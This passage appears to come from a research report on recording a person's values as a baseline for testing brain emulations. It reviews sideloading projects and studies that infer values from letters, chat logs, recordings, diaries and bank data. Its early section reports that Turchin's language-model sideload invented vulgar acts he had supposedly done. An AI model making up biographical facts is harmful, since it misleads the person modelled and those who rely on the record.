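After about a month of work, Turchin estimated that his sideload got 70 percent of facts right and 20 percent of his style and personality, which he calls "vibe". He rated its ability to produce brilliant new insights near zero. These estimates are his own impressions of a model of himself, and *Sideloading* explains how he arrived at them.

To test the sideload's factual accuracy, he asked it a standard set of questions about kindergarten, school, university, his friends and what he did in particular years. He acknowledges that it does better under questioning than its data would suggest, because he knew what general questions to expect and had already written down the answers. He estimates that the files held only about a tenth of the memories he could have put into words. The 70 percent score therefore mostly measures how well the model could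 find and repeat what he had given it, and is weak evidence of how it would do on held-out items.

He tested vibe by reading each answer and deciding whether it was "me" or "not me", but he soon tired of this and lost the ability to judge. He also showed samples to two friends. He tested insights by asking the sideload to write an interesting tweet. The result was usually banal, and it got no response when he posted it.

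Some of the errors Turchin lists would matter a great deal in a record of values. The sideload was more aggressive and vulgar than he is and made up vulgar things he had supposedly done. He attributes this to the language model's stereotypes about men of his age and nationality. The sideload also tended to answer complex questions like an AI assistant and often ignored subtle instructions such as "be more gentle". Some models refused to discuss sex, violence or politics. Where the mindfile was thin, the language model filled the gap with a stereotype or with its makers' idea of good behaviour, and a reader could easily mistake either for Turchin's own view. Turchin reports that such failures became rarer during 2024 and expects better models to reduce them further, but a better model's guesses might also be harder to spot.

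The sideload once traced his interest in transhumanism, the movement to extend human abilities with technology, to events in his kindergarten. He found this explanation logical and had never thought of it before. It might be a discovery about him, or a story that a fluent writer could make out of any childhood. His account gives no way to tell which, and his finding it convincing is weak evidence because the story flattered him.

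Turchin warns that talking to a sideload for a long time can also change the person it models, who may pick up its way of speaking and perhaps false memories. If the person's answers drift towards the model's, the two will agree more even though the model hasn't improved. Anyone who wants both a sideload and a baseline should finish the questionnaires and interviews before talking to the sideload, and keep that record unchanged.

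### Igor Kiriluk

Early in 2026 Turchin began to build a model of his friend Igor Kiriluk, a Russian researcher and transhumanist who had died suddenly in September 2022 at the age of 47. The material came to about 4,000 pages, including some 2,000 pages of private communications and 1,300 pages of scientific publications, along with memories, recordings and photographs from Kiriluk's mother, who gave permission for the project. Kiriluk had kept no diary. The model was a reconstruction from records rather than a sideload in the strict sense, which depends on correction by the person it imitates.

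Turchin used an AI programming tool to turn the mindfile into an agent that remembers its conversations, restarts itself every half hour to plan what to do next, and lives in a virtual garden. Kiriluk's closest friend, Sergey Kamenev, said the agent conveyed Kiriluk's style, slang and interests very accurately. Some other people disliked it, mostly because of their views on consciousness or their Christian faith. Turchin says it often forgets things, keeps returning to Kiriluk's unfinished doctorate and needs someone to correct its errors every day.

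Kiriluk can no longer correct the model himself, so other people have to. The software updates its knowledge after conversations and gives extra weight to information from a few trusted people. This helps with plain facts. An early version, for example, would accept that one of his articles had been published, then later talk about finishing it. Relying on other people's corrections is much riskier for values. If his mother remembers him as more dutiful than he was, her corrections will make the model more dutiful, and nobody is in a position to object. Turchin had already noted in *Digital Immortality* that a reconstruction can match relatives' expectations completely when they are both the source of information and the judges. He meant this as an argument for using their memories, but it also means that their approval can't show that the model is right.

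Kamenev praised the model for its style, slang and interests, but two members of the same circle could share all three and still disagree about whether to lend money to a friend or keep a promise that had become difficult. The private messages might have allowed a better test. Before building the model, Turchin could have set aside every conversation in which someone asked Kiriluk for help or offered him a job, then given the model only the request and compared its reply with his. Kiriluk would not need to be alive to correct the model, because the messages already record what he decided.

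### Whether a finite record can pin a person down

All these projects assume that a limited amount of information can determine what a particular person is like. Turchin illustrates the difficulty with a sequence of numbers. Anyone who sees 1, 4, 9, 16, 25 will guess that the rule is *t*², and that the next number is 36. But the rule

*t*² + (*t* − 1)(*t* − 2)(*t* − 3)(*t* − 4)(*t* − 5)

gives the same first five numbers and then 156. We prefer the first rule because it is simpler, which is reasonable for number puzzles. Turchin accepts that a human mind is nowhere near simple enough for this to work. He estimates that everything a person says and does in 70 years amounts to about 2 terabytes of data, some 5,000 times less than it would take to describe the brain's connections. He therefore gives up on recovering the brain from behaviour and aims only to predict behaviour, with some error.

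The essayist Gwern starts from a similar mismatch in *How Complex Are Individual Differences?* but reaches a more hopeful conclusion. By a standard estimate, an emulated brain would need about 8,000 terabytes of storage, while a person who typed for every waking minute of their life would produce only about 22 gigabytes. But Gwern argues that most of what the brain holds is either redundant or common to all humans, such as the machinery for seeing and moving. Memory experiments from the 1980s suggest that people retain only about a billion bits over a lifetime, or 125 megabytes. People can also lose a good deal of brain tissue, even a whole hemisphere, and remain recognisably themselves. On this view, a record has to supply only the difference between a particular person and a generic human, which may be small.

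Gwern adds that personal traits are linked. Genes account for about half of the differences between people across thousands of measured traits, and a few numbers such as IQ and the Big Five predict a surprisingly wide range of outcomes. The part of a person's answers that changes from day to day may be random, in which case a copy need not reproduce it. Using test-retest agreement as a benchmark rests on the same idea. A copy also doesn't need a record of a forgotten event if the event's effects are visible. If childhood abuse left someone unable to form romantic relationships, their life will show that inability even if nobody remembers the abuse.

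This makes it plausible that a few megabytes could describe someone quite well, but the predictions Gwern cites are much less impressive for one individual. A small sample of Facebook posts predicted 9 to 17 percent of the variation between people in Big Five traits. That is a correlation of about 0.3 to 0.4, no better than the best result from the Zurich classroom. Gwern agrees that IQ and the Big Five alone are "nowhere near enough" to preserve a person's identity.

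The main difficulty with values is finding out how a person ranks them, rather than the amount of information involved. There are 3,628,800 ways to rank Schwartz's ten values, so a full ranking takes about 22 bits, which is less than three letters of ordinary text. Twenty years of emails about train times and invoices may contain no evidence of the correct ranking, while one letter about whether to leave a sick husband may reveal a good deal. Gwern's point about visible effects has the same limit, because a person's willingness to betray a friend for money shows in their life only if someone once offered them money to do it.

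Therefore, neither a mindfile full of correct facts nor a perfect imitation of a person's voice necessarily shows what that person values. Some of the facts are evidence of values, because a biography records decisions. But when a sideload correctly reports that Turchin took a certain job, it is repeating a line from its prompt, and a model with different priorities could do the same. None of his three scores measures whether the sideload would make the choices he would.

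A living person could test their sideload fairly easily by writing down what they would do in fifty hard cases from their own life, sealing the answers, and only then putting the same cases to the sideload. They should also answer the fifty again a few weeks later, to use the consistency of their own answers as the benchmark. This would only compare stated choices. To test the sideload against their actual conduct, the person would have to keep some real decisions out of the mindfile from the start, before the answers had been shown to them or the model.

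## What letters, posts and private messages reveal about a person's values

Most of the material Turchin used to model Kiriluk was writing Kiriluk had produced for other reasons. People usually write letters, posts and messages to pass on news, ask for something or keep a friendship going, and few expect anyone to study this writing for evidence of their values. Researchers have studied personal writing since at least 1930, first by having people read it, later by counting words, and now also by using language models.

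### Allport and the letters from Jenny

The American psychologist Gordon Allport argued for this kind of evidence in *The Use of Personal Documents in Psychological Science* (1942), which he wrote for the Social Science Research Council. He did not reject tests and statistics, but he thought they described people in general better than they described any one person, because they miss how the parts of a personality fit together. A test might show that a mother rates both independence and family highly. Ten years of her letters might also show which she gave up when her son married someone she disliked. Schwartz expects values to guide people most in conflicts like this one.

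Allport's best-known example is a series of letters that a woman he called Jenny wrote between 1926 and 1938 to a couple, Glenn and Isabel, often about her son. Allport asked people to read the letters and describe her, and most of them mentioned the same few qualities, including suspicion, self-centredness and independence. Alfred Baldwin (1942) instead counted which subjects and feelings tended to appear together in the letters, and Jeffery Paige analysed them by computer in the 1960s. In *Modern Text Mining of Gordon Allport's Classic Study*, Gorman and Zhu (2017) used newer text-analysis tools to replicate findings from both earlier studies, and also found new themes and changes over time.

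Researchers working decades apart found the same patterns in Jenny's letters, so the patterns are probably not one reader's invention. But they all studied the same letters, so anything Jenny left out or exaggerated would mislead them all in the same way. Suspicion and self-centredness are also traits rather than values, so a reader can be sure that Jenny was suspicious without knowing whether she would have chosen her independence over her son.

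In *An Experimental Comparison of Statistical and Case History Methods of Attitude Research* (1930), Samuel Stouffer had judges rate the attitudes of 238 students from papers the students had written about their own experiences. He then compared the ratings with the students' scores on an attitude test. He gave the judges all 238 papers, including a few that seemed inadequate, although he thought that discarding the weak ones would probably have raised the agreement slightly. Collections of old letters are usually more selective, because recipients keep the letters they treasure and families burn the embarrassing ones. Later studies of values kept his basic design but used software instead of judges.

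### Counting words

The simplest software counts words. Ponizovskiy and colleagues (2020) developed the Personal Values Dictionary, which lists words that refer to each of Schwartz's ten values. If 12 of the 4,000 words in someone's letters are on the tradition list, the writer scores 0.3 percent for tradition. A researcher can compare this score with other writers' scores or with the writer's own questionnaire answers.

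In *Values in Words* (2015), Boyd and colleagues took their categories of values from people's own writing. They asked people to write about what mattered to them and used software to find words that tended to occur together, such as words about family. They concluded that this writing predicted people's everyday behaviour better than a standard values questionnaire did. But the participants had described that behaviour in their own words. Someone who likes writing about family will mention family when describing both their values and their week, even if they do no more for their relatives than anyone else.

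Word counts also miss much of what a human reader would notice. "I'm sick of our family traditions" would raise the writer's score for tradition. "I drove up and sat with Dad until the nurse came" might add nothing to a score for benevolence, although it is much better evidence than a sentence containing the word "kindness". These errors would not average out in a baseline, because one person's odd habits of speech affect every letter.

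### A month of conversation with a chatbot

A language model can use a whole exchange, including who did what and why. In *AI and My Values*, Yun, Su and Wang (2026) tested whether such a model could work out a person's values from small talk. They asked 20 people in their twenties to chat with "Day", a chatbot they had instructed to behave like a good friend and bring up new topics. Its instructions did not mention values. Participants sent an average of 159 messages over 24 days, on topics including rodeos, recipes and exam pressure.

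The participants also filled in the 57-item version of the PVQ, which has three items for each of 19 values. A language model then received each person's chat log, predicted their answers to the same 57 items and gave a reason for each. Its predictions matched the person's rating exactly 30.1 percent of the time and came within one point on the six-point scale 63.6 percent of the time.

The model did better than random guessing, which would match exactly one time in six and come within a point at most half the time. But a model could do that without any information about the person. People tend to rate values such as independent thought highly, so a model that gave everyone a 5 for them would often be close. Yun and colleagues therefore also reported weighted kappa, a statistic that is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance, given how often the person and the model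 use each rating. Large disagreements lower it more than small ones.

| Value | Exact match | Within one point | Weighted kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humility | 28.6% | 58.7% | 0.48 |
| Achievement | 46.0% | 79.4% | 0.41 |
| Tradition | 19.0% | 54.0% | 0.15 |
| Power through wealth | 22.2% | 49.2% | 0.11 |
| Security of society | 20.6% | 54.0% | 0.08 |
| Self-direction of thought | 38.1% | 74.6% | 0.01 |

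The last row shows how misleading the percentages can be. The model came within a point of people's ratings for self-direction of thought three times in four, but its kappa was almost zero, so it was hardly better than chance at telling who cared more about it. Across all 19 values, the average kappa was about 0.25. (The percentages fit 63 answers per value, which would mean 21 people, although the paper reports 20.)

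The model tended to overestimate self-direction and underestimate tradition and power. Yun and colleagues suspect that this bias came from its training data. A bias that affected everyone equally might do little harm in a baseline. If the same model analyzed the person's messages before the scan and the emulation's messages afterwards, both profiles would contain the same error, and comparing them would cancel it out.

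However, many of the errors depended on what a person happened to mention, and those would not cancel out. One participant rated being wealthy 5, but the model gave him a 2, partly because he had told Day about a cheap but good kebab he had for lunch. Another, who enjoyed provoking reactions from the chatbot, gave himself a 2 for wanting power over other people, but the model gave him a 5. An emulation would have different experiences and conversations from the original, so its profile could differ for similarly trivial reasons, and a tester might mistake the difference for a change in values.

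Participants also compared two unlabelled charts of their values, one from their own questionnaire and one from the model's answers. Fifteen of the 20 thought the questionnaire's chart represented them better. With only 20 people, random choices would produce a split at least this uneven about 4 percent of the time. Participants may also have preferred the questionnaire's chart because they recognised the answers they had just given. Still, some of the disagreements came from the questionnaire. One woman who preferred the model's chart found that she had misread several questions, and another said that Koreans tend to choose answers in the middle of the scale.

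In another part of the study, participants rated unlabelled answers that a model had written in their name to questions such as what the wealthy owe to society. They scored how much each answer was like them from 1 to 6. On questions the participants had written themselves, answers based on the chat log averaged 4.83, compared with 4.62 for answers based only on their 19 questionnaire scores and 3.70 for answers based on random values. A month of conversation improved the ratings only slightly over the questionnaire scores alone. Some of that gain may be due to style, because the ratings reflected both an answer's content and its wording.

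Thirteen participants ended the study convinced that AI can understand human values. This is weak evidence that it can, because the model's explanations were persuasive even when they were poor. One man had given the stability of his country a 5, and the model gave it a 2, explaining that he never really thought about it. He read this and agreed, although the subject had just not come up in the chats. If he had filled in the questionnaire after reading the model's explanation, his answer might have moved towards the model's, and the result would have counted in the study as a success for the model.

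### A separate profile for each relationship

Day was a new acquaintance to everyone, whereas Koo, Rashed and Jahanbakhsh (2026), in *Value Faces*, used conversations that people had already had with friends, relatives and colleagues. Eighteen participants, half of them aged 19 or younger, uploaded 79 chat logs in total from iMessage, WhatsApp, Discord and Slack. Each log covered one correspondent or one group and went back at least two months. The researchers built a separate profile of ten values from each log to see how the values a person expresses, which they call "demonstrated values", change from one relationship to another.

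They first divided each log into conversations, starting a new one whenever nobody had written for two hours. In pilot tests, gaps of less than an hour often split a single discussion, while gaps of more than four hours joined discussions of different topics. The exact choice made little difference, since redividing three logs with gaps from half an hour to twelve hours produced profiles that correlated at 0.989 or higher with the originals.

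A language model then rated the participant on each value in each conversation, from 1 (rejected the value or acted against it) to 5 (strongly demonstrated it). If the conversation had no bearing on a value, the model had to record "no data". For tradition, someone who mocked an old custom would get a 1, while someone who only arranged a lift to the airport would get "no data". In pilot tests without this option, models gave low ratings to values that had not come up. Yun and colleagues' model made the same mistake about the stability of society.

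The model also gave each conversation an insight score from 0 to 100 for how much it revealed about the person's values, and each rating a confidence score from 0 to 100. The profile is an average of the ratings in which each rating has the weight

*w* = [(1 − α) + α × insight/100] × confidence/100

The number α sets how much the insight score matters, and Koo and colleagues chose 0.8. An insight score of 0 then makes the part in square brackets 0.2, a score of 50 makes it 0.6, and a score of 100 makes it 1. If two conversations have equal confidence, one with a score of 100 counts five times as much as one with a score of 0.

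Suppose a woman's messages to her brother include two conversations that bear on benevolence. In one, they spend an hour planning their father's care, and the model rates her 5 with an insight score of 90 and a confidence of 80. In the other, she replies curtly about a parking space, and the model rates her 2 with an insight score of 10 and a confidence of 30. The first rating has a weight of 0.92 × 0.8, or about 0.74, and the second has a weight of 0.28 × 0.3, or about 0.08. Her weighted average is about 4.7, while a plain average would be 3.5.

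This seems sensible if the curt reply was just written in haste. But the instructions to the model describe the top of the insight scale as "introspective", so the weighting favours conversations in which people reflect on themselves over those in which they act. Koo and colleagues chose 0.8 because pilot participants found it gave profiles closer to their own understanding of each relationship. Like Turchin's corrections to his sideload, this could build people's mistaken views of themselves into the profile.

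The researchers couldn't ask outside readers to check the ratings without showing them private conversations, so they compared language models' ratings with one another. Twelve models rated the same 245 conversations from the researchers' own chats. On the five-point scale, two models' ratings of the same value in the same conversation differed by an average of 0.84 points. The models mostly agreed on the order of the ten values in each profile, with an average rank correlation of 0.81. Like Jenny's readers, the models could all make the same mistakes, since they learned from much of the same text.

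### How well the profiles matched the relationships

Koo and colleagues first tested whether the profiles differed from one relationship to another. They built a profile for each log from 70 percent of its conversations, then used the ratings of a held-out conversation to guess which log it came from. The guesses were right 36.8 percent of the time, against 23.0 percent by chance, and beat chance for 16 of the 18 participants. The values people express therefore vary with whom they are writing to, although most guesses were still wrong.

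Some of this variation comes from the subject of the conversation. One participant scored high on achievement in a group about speedrunning, in which players try to finish video games as fast as possible. He attributed the score to what the group talked about. It might show how much he values achievement, or only that the topic of finishing games faster leads people to talk about achievement.

The second test compared the profiles with participants' own impressions. Before seeing any results, participants read up to ten statements of the form "I show more achievement toward my adviser than toward my friends" and said how much they agreed with each. Their non-neutral answers matched the direction the system had found 71.2 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent by chance. Participants were more likely to agree with the system when it had found a larger difference.

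However, Koo and colleagues chose the statements for their large differences. For each participant, the system compared every value across every pair of logs and kept the ten largest statistically significant differences. They did this because people are poor judges of small differences in how they come across, and a disagreement about one would not show whether the participant or the system was wrong. The 71.2 percent therefore applies only to the system's clearest findings. Someone with four logs has six pairs, and so 60 comparisons, about three of which would be significant by chance even if the person expressed the same values to everyone.

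Common sense might also explain much of the agreement. A stranger who knew only that one log was with an academic adviser and the other with friends could probably guess which showed more achievement. The study did not include such guesses, so we don't know how much reading the messages improved on them.

Koo and colleagues also found that the ratings fit the circular arrangement of values in Schwartz's theory. Neighbouring values, such as stimulation and hedonism, had an average correlation of 0.26, while opposing values had an average correlation of −0.17. This suggests the ratings aren't just noise. But the researchers had told the model that it specialised in Schwartz's theory and had given it his definitions, so some of the pattern may have come from the model's knowledge of the theory.

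### Different values for different correspondents

The sociologist Erving Goffman compared social life to a performance in which people present a different "front" to each audience, and the participants' explanations fit this well. One man scored higher on power and lower on benevolence in a group project he led than in one where he was an ordinary member. He thought this was because, as leader, he had to direct people and take responsibility. His priorities may have been the same in both projects.

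A baseline that mixed all of someone's messages would therefore depend on whom they wrote to most. If a manager's surviving messages are mainly to staff, the profile will describe them as a manager. All of Jenny's published letters went to the same couple, so they can't show how she wrote to anyone else. Koo and colleagues do not treat any one profile as more authentic than another, and they warn against treating what people express as a poor measurement of an underlying trait. That is reasonable for a tool meant to help people reflect on themselves, but someone checking an emulation wants to know the person's underlying values.

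One participant thought that the values that varied most across her relationships described how she treats different people, while those that stayed the same described her. If someone shows strong benevolence to a boss, a brother and a group of strangers who play the same game, their role in any one relationship is unlikely to explain it. But a value whose score varies may still be important to the person. Someone who deeply values independence may keep quiet about it with a strict father and a strict employer, so the variation could reflect their circumstances.

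Testers could also compare the emulation's messages to a sister with the original person's messages to her. They would need to keep a separate log for each correspondent, which raises the question of the correspondents' privacy. The comparison would still be imperfect because the sister would presumably know she was writing to an emulation. She might be more careful or distant than before, and the emulation might respond to that change.

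### Values that nobody mentions

A value can be missing from someone's messages because they don't hold it, because nothing has threatened it, or because they talk about it somewhere else. The "no data" option keeps a model from treating an absent value as one the person doesn't hold, but the profile still lacks evidence about that value. In *Value Faces*, self-direction, stimulation and conformity received a rating in more than 94 percent of conversations, compared with 21 percent for universalism and 18 percent for tradition. The average log had about 74 conversations, so a typical profile's score for tradition rested on about 13 of them, some of which may have mentioned it only in passing.

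Economic games barely test tradition either, so everyday messages are weakest on one of the values for which a baseline most needs more evidence. The problem may be worse for people who hold the value most securely. A woman who has gone to the same church all her life has little reason to explain to her husband why she goes, while a woman who has just left it may write about it for months. A program that counted references to religion could rank the woman who left higher on tradition.

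Text also misses conversations people have by other means, which are often the important ones. One of Koo and colleagues' participants texted his friends but called his father about anything substantive. Another said he has important conversations by phone or in person. In pilot sessions, some people admitted withholding conversations they considered too sensitive. Those might well include messages about an affair, a debt or a quarrel over a will, where a person's priorities would be easiest to see.

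Even when the text is complete, its meaning may depend on something outside it. In one participant's log, apparent threats and religious language were an inside joke about the film *The Exorcist*. The model rated another participant low on universalism because of a joke he had made to his mother. The people who wrote these messages could explain them straight away, but nobody could ask the original person after a destructive scan. Anyone who wants to use their messages in a baseline should therefore review the surprising ratings and the gaps while they can still explain them, and record their explanations separately from the model's ratings.

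### Agreement with the person and prediction of choices

*The Accuracy of Personality Judgment*, a textbook chapter, gives two main ways to check a judgement about someone's personality. The first is whether different judges agree, including the person being judged. The second is whether the judgement predicts what the person does. Yun and colleagues and Koo and colleagues used only the first. One study compared a model's answers with people's questionnaire answers, and the other compared a model's ratings with people's impressions of their own relationships. Neither tested whether messages could predict a decision. Boyd and colleagues came closer, but they predicted people's own accounts of their behaviour.

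The difference matters because people can be wrong about themselves. One of Yun and colleagues' participants gave caring for nature a 5, while the model gave it a 2. On reflection, she said she cares a lot about nature but does little to help it. Judged against her self-report, the model made a large error, but its rating might have been a better guide to whether she would give up a holiday to protect a forest. The study had no way to test this.

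The chat logs did contain decisions that could have served as a test. One participant told Day about a referral for a job in quantitative finance. The pay was good, and they thought the money could help make the world greener, but they had not enjoyed preparing for the assessment and preferred work on sustainability. They put off applying until all the places were filled. If researchers had used this story as a held-out item, a correct prediction would have been better evidence than a matching questionnaire score, but it would not have shown whether the person had acted on a value, disliked the work or tended to put things off.

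## Recordings and logs of what people do from day to day

Messages record a decision only if somebody writes about it. The participant who passed up a finance job happened to mention it to a chatbot. Lifelogs, sound recordings and bank statements capture what people do whether or not they think it worth mentioning, and people can answer short questionnaires during the day about what they did while they still remember it.

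### An archive of almost everything

MyLifeBits was a Microsoft Research project that began in 2001 and tried to store everything about one man, the computer scientist Gordon Bell. Gemmell, Bell and Lueder (2006) describe in *MyLifeBits* how the system first held scanned articles, books, music and photos, along with email and office documents. It later added web pages, phone calls, meetings, conversations in rooms, keystrokes and mouse clicks. A camera called SenseCam, which hung from the neck, could take one or two thousand pictures a day. In 2005 the Los Angeles Times' *Turning Your Life Into Bits, Indexed* reported that Bell had tested it for a few hours a day. He had stopped using the camera by 2016 but went on collecting other material until he died in 2024.

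The archive held 206,000 items in May 2005. In January 2008 Bell (2008) counted 460,000, including 101,541 emails, 98,813 web pages and 66,138 pictures, so it had grown by about 260 items a day. His inventory sorts them only by file type. If the coffee buyer had kept such an archive, the inventory would not distinguish the email in which she resigned because her employer wanted her to lie from an email about lunch. The software let Bell add notes to items, so a person could mark the decisions by hand, but at ten seconds an item, going through the 2008 archive would take almost 1,300 hours.

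Even when someone has marked a decision in a recording, the recording may not show the alternatives. A picture of a woman at her father's bedside looks the same whether she cancelled a holiday to be there or had nothing else to do. If she turned down an invitation by not answering it, there may be nothing to mark. Keystroke logs do record some of the options a person considered and rejected. If she types an angry reply, deletes it and sends a polite one, the log keeps both replies.

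Bell and Gemmell suggested in their Scientific American article *A Digital Life* that computers could analyse a person's lifelog and point out when the person spends too little time on their highest priorities. The program would need to get those priorities from another source, because if it inferred them from how the person spent their time, it would never find a mismatch. A baseline of someone's values for brain emulation would also need other sources, because hours spent at work may reflect ambition, debt or a demanding boss.

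### Short clips of sound

The Electronically Activated Recorder (EAR) captures far less than Bell did, but researchers have used it with hundreds of people. It is a small device or phone app that records the surrounding sound at intervals, for less than a minute each time. The wearer doesn't know when it is recording. *Cross-species conversations*, a study of how people talk to their pets, cites evidence that wearers stop thinking about the device within about two hours. According to *Conversational Time Travel*, 30-second clips cover about 2.5 percent of the day.

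*Eavesdropping on Character* (Bollich, Doris and colleagues, 2015) used the EAR to test whether people differ consistently in how well they treat others. It combined recordings of 186 people from three studies. Eleven women with rheumatoid arthritis wore the device on two weekends four weeks apart, and 73 healthy adults in a meditation trial wore it on two weekends about ten weeks apart. The other 102 people, who were women with breast cancer and the partners they lived with, wore it on one weekend. Speech was audible in 19,063 clips, or less than an hour and a half of sound per person.

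Three coders listened to each clip in which the participant spoke and noted which of 14 behaviours it contained. Seven were positive, such as apologising, showing affection and offering help, and seven were negative, such as bragging, blaming and criticising. Participants differed a good deal in how often they did these things. On average they criticised someone in 4.6 percent of their clips, but one woman did so in 22.2 percent and ten people did so in none.

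Bollich and colleagues then correlated each person's rate on one weekend with their rate on the other. The average correlation was 0.47 in the arthritis group and 0.52 in the meditation group. For comparison, they did the same with words that have no moral content, such as prepositions and numbers, and the averages were 0.26 and 0.45. Moral conduct was therefore at least as consistent as these habits of speech. But some behaviours were much more consistent than others, as a selection from the meditation group shows.

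| Behaviour | Agreement between coders | Correlation between weekends |
|---|---|---|
| Apologising | 0.98 | 0.84 |
| Offering help or support | 0.27 | 0.83 |
| Complaining | 0.69 | 0.78 |
| Showing affection | 0.89 | 0.58 |
| Praising | 0.70 | 0.30 |
| Showing gratitude | 0.93 | 0.05 |
| Bragging | 0.53 | 0.01 |

The figure of 0.83 for helping probably overstates how consistent the participants were. The coders agreed poorly about who helped most, and the same coder coded both of a person's weekends. If some coders counted "I'll get the door" as help and others did not, the people they listened to would appear to differ in the same way on both weekends. The coders agreed almost perfectly about gratitude, but how often people thanked others on one weekend barely predicted how often they did on the next. An emulation that said "thank you" half as often as the person did on their recorded weekend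 would therefore be little cause for concern.

The device also can't record someone silently cheating on a test, and it is unlikely to capture an act of heroism in a single weekend. Bollich and colleagues acknowledge that the clips are too short to show much context and do not reveal motives. They also could not rule out that people behaved consistently because their situations stayed the same, rather than because of their characters. A man who lives with a difficult relative may complain every weekend but would stop if he moved out. An emulation would be in a different situation from the start, so its behavior might differ from what was recorded.

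### Questions during the day

Experience sampling captures some of what a microphone misses. A phone prompts people several times a day to answer a few questions about what they are doing or have just done. Because they are describing the past hour rather than the past year, they have had less time to forget what happened or embellish it.

Hofmann, Wisneski and colleagues (2014), in *Morality in everyday life*, sent 1,252 adults in the United States and Canada five prompts a day for three days. Each prompt asked whether, in the past hour, they had done something moral or immoral, been the target of such an act, seen one, or heard about one. If so, they described it in their own words and rated their emotions. Of their 13,240 reports, 28.9 percent mentioned a moral or immoral event, or about three per person. This figure includes acts that participants only witnessed or heard about, so their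 own moral and immoral acts were fewer.

About half of the events concerned care or harm. Fairness accounted for 13.9 percent and honesty for 12.8 percent, while authority, sanctity and loyalty accounted for about 5 percent each. Hofmann and colleagues found that liberals mentioned fairness, liberty and honesty more often than conservatives did, and conservatives mentioned loyalty, authority and sanctity more often. The researchers describe these differences as a matter of nuance. The reports contain evidence that a recording of the same events would lack. If two people hear a teenager swear at his grandmother and only one reports it as immoral, that difference may reflect how much each values respect for elders.

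Religious and nonreligious participants did not differ in how often they reported doing good or bad things, and independent judges rated the deeds of both groups as equally right or wrong. But religious people felt more guilt, embarrassment and disgust after their bad deeds, and more pride and gratitude after their good ones. A log of actions alone would not have shown this difference. It also would not show whether an emulation that behaved as the person had no longer felt guilty about lying.

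The disadvantage of asking is that people choose what to admit. Someone who thinks of himself as honest may not count a small lie to a customer as immoral, or may prefer not to type it into a phone. Participants also weren't asked what else they could have done, although a prompt sent within an hour of the act would be a good opportunity to ask.

### Which values show in what people do

*Behavioral Signatures of Values in Everyday Behavior in Retrospective and Real-Time Self-Reports* (Skimina, Cieciuch and colleagues, 2019) compared a wide range of everyday acts with answers to the PVQ, which Hofmann and colleagues had not used. In the first study, 703 Poles reported how often in the past year they had done each of 209 things, from washing dishes to betting on sports, and completed the 57-item PVQ about two weeks later. The researchers had not chosen the acts to match particular values, so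 the study gives an idea of how much an ordinary log might reveal.

Most of the correlations were weak. The table shows some of the strongest and several that might be expected to be strong, all adjusted for age and gender.

| Value | Reported act | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Tradition | Gave a blessing at a meal | 0.36 |
| Tradition | Attended a religious service | 0.33 |
| Self-direction of thought | Bought a book | 0.32 |
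| Hedonism | Became intoxicated | 0.26 |
| Protection of nature | Changed a habit to have less impact on the environment | 0.25 |
| Concern for equality and justice | Donated money to charity | 0.05 |
| Caring for people close to one | Volunteered for a club or organisation | 0.04 |
| Caring for people close to one | Donated money to charity | −0.01 |

Giving to charity was almost unrelated to how much people in this sample said they cared about others, although it is the behaviour economists most often use to check their games. Part of the reason may be that benevolence in Schwartz's theory concerns family and friends, while charities mostly help strangers. Skimina and colleagues also discuss acts that express opposite values in different people. One donor may give out of sympathy and another because wealthy people in his town are expected to. Across a large group the two motives cancel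 out, so the correlation is near zero even though each person's giving expresses something they value.

Combining acts strengthened the correlations. For each value, Skimina and colleagues combined the ten acts that correlated with it most strongly, and the combined scores correlated with the values at 0.25 to 0.45, with an average of 0.32. But they picked the acts and measured the correlations in the same data, which inflates the result. If 209 acts were unrelated to a value and to each other, the best ten would each correlate with it at about 0.09 by chance in a sample of this size, and their combined score would correlate at about 0.28. Real acts overlap (for example, people who get drunk also get hangovers), which lowers that figure, and the strongest single correlations are far too large to be due to chance. Still, the average of 0.32 would probably fall in a new group of people.

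Researchers who choose acts in advance find a similar ranking of values. In *Values and Behavior*, Bardi and Schwartz (2003) found that tradition and stimulation were strongly related to the behaviours that express them, hedonism, power, universalism and self-direction moderately, and security, conformity, achievement and benevolence only marginally. One plausible explanation for benevolence's weak link to behaviour is that nearly everyone looks after a sick child, whatever they value, because other people would be appalled if they didn't.

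The strong result for tradition is useful for a baseline, because games and everyday messages reveal so little about it. The woman who has gone to the same church all her life and never writes about it would still have a phone location history that places her there every Sunday. The evidence is narrow, since almost all the believers in the Polish sample were Catholic and in many traditions the important acts happen at home. A location history also can't show whether she goes because of her faith or to keep her husband company.

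People reported their own behaviour in both comparisons, so someone who wanted to appear devout could exaggerate both their values and their churchgoing. Skimina and colleagues' second study relied less on memory by prompting 374 people seven times a day for a week. Participants wrote down what they had been doing in the past 15 minutes and rated how important each of nine values had been to them while doing it. This produced 9,416 acts, each with a stated motive. If the coffee buyer had taken part, she could have recorded on a Saturday morning whether fairness was on her mind in the shop. Her receipts don't include that information, although her answer might be a justification she thought of on the spot.

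### What a year of spending predicts

Bank records avoid the problem of self-reporting because the bank writes them. Gladstone, Matz and Lemaire (2019), in *Can Psychological Traits Be Inferred from Spending?*, studied 2,193 users of a British app that shows a person's bank accounts and credit cards on one screen. The users answered a short personality survey and let the researchers link it to a year of their transactions, about two million in all.

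The researchers calculated what share of each person's spending went to each of 279 categories, such as supermarkets, flights and donations. They used shares so that a rich person and a poor one with the same pattern of spending would look alike. They also grouped shops that the same people tended to use, such as Costa and Starbucks. They then predicted each trait with a random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees. Each tree sorts people by a series of questions, such as whether they spend a lot on eating out. The researchers trained the random forest on 90 percent of the people, tested it on the other 10 percent, and repeated this until everyone had been in a test group.

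Predicted and actual scores correlated at an average of 0.15 for the Big Five traits and at 0.33 for materialism, which the survey measured with three questions about luxury and possessions. Materialism is the closest of these traits to a value in Schwartz's sense, since it resembles the wish for power through wealth. If both sets of scores follow a bell curve, a correlation of 0.33 means the predictions would correctly classify someone as more or less materialistic than average about 61 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent by chance. With a correlation of 0.15, the figure is about 55 percent.

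As one might expect, materialistic people spent a larger share on jewellery and a smaller share on donations, and agreeable people donated more. But agreeableness, which covers sympathy and warmth, was the only Big Five trait that a person's age and gender predicted better than their spending did. That is a discouraging result for inferring kindness from bank records.

Studies that predicted the Big Five from Facebook likes and posts had done considerably better. Gladstone and colleagues suggest that people use Facebook to tell others who they are, while spending leaves traces not intended as messages. People also describe who they think they are when they answer a personality survey, so it is not surprising that posts match their answers more closely. Because the study compared spending with survey answers, it cannot show whether spending is the better guide to what a person would do. It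 may also have underestimated the link between materialism and spending, because it measured materialism with just three questions, which is imprecise. Correcting for this raised the correlation to 0.42.

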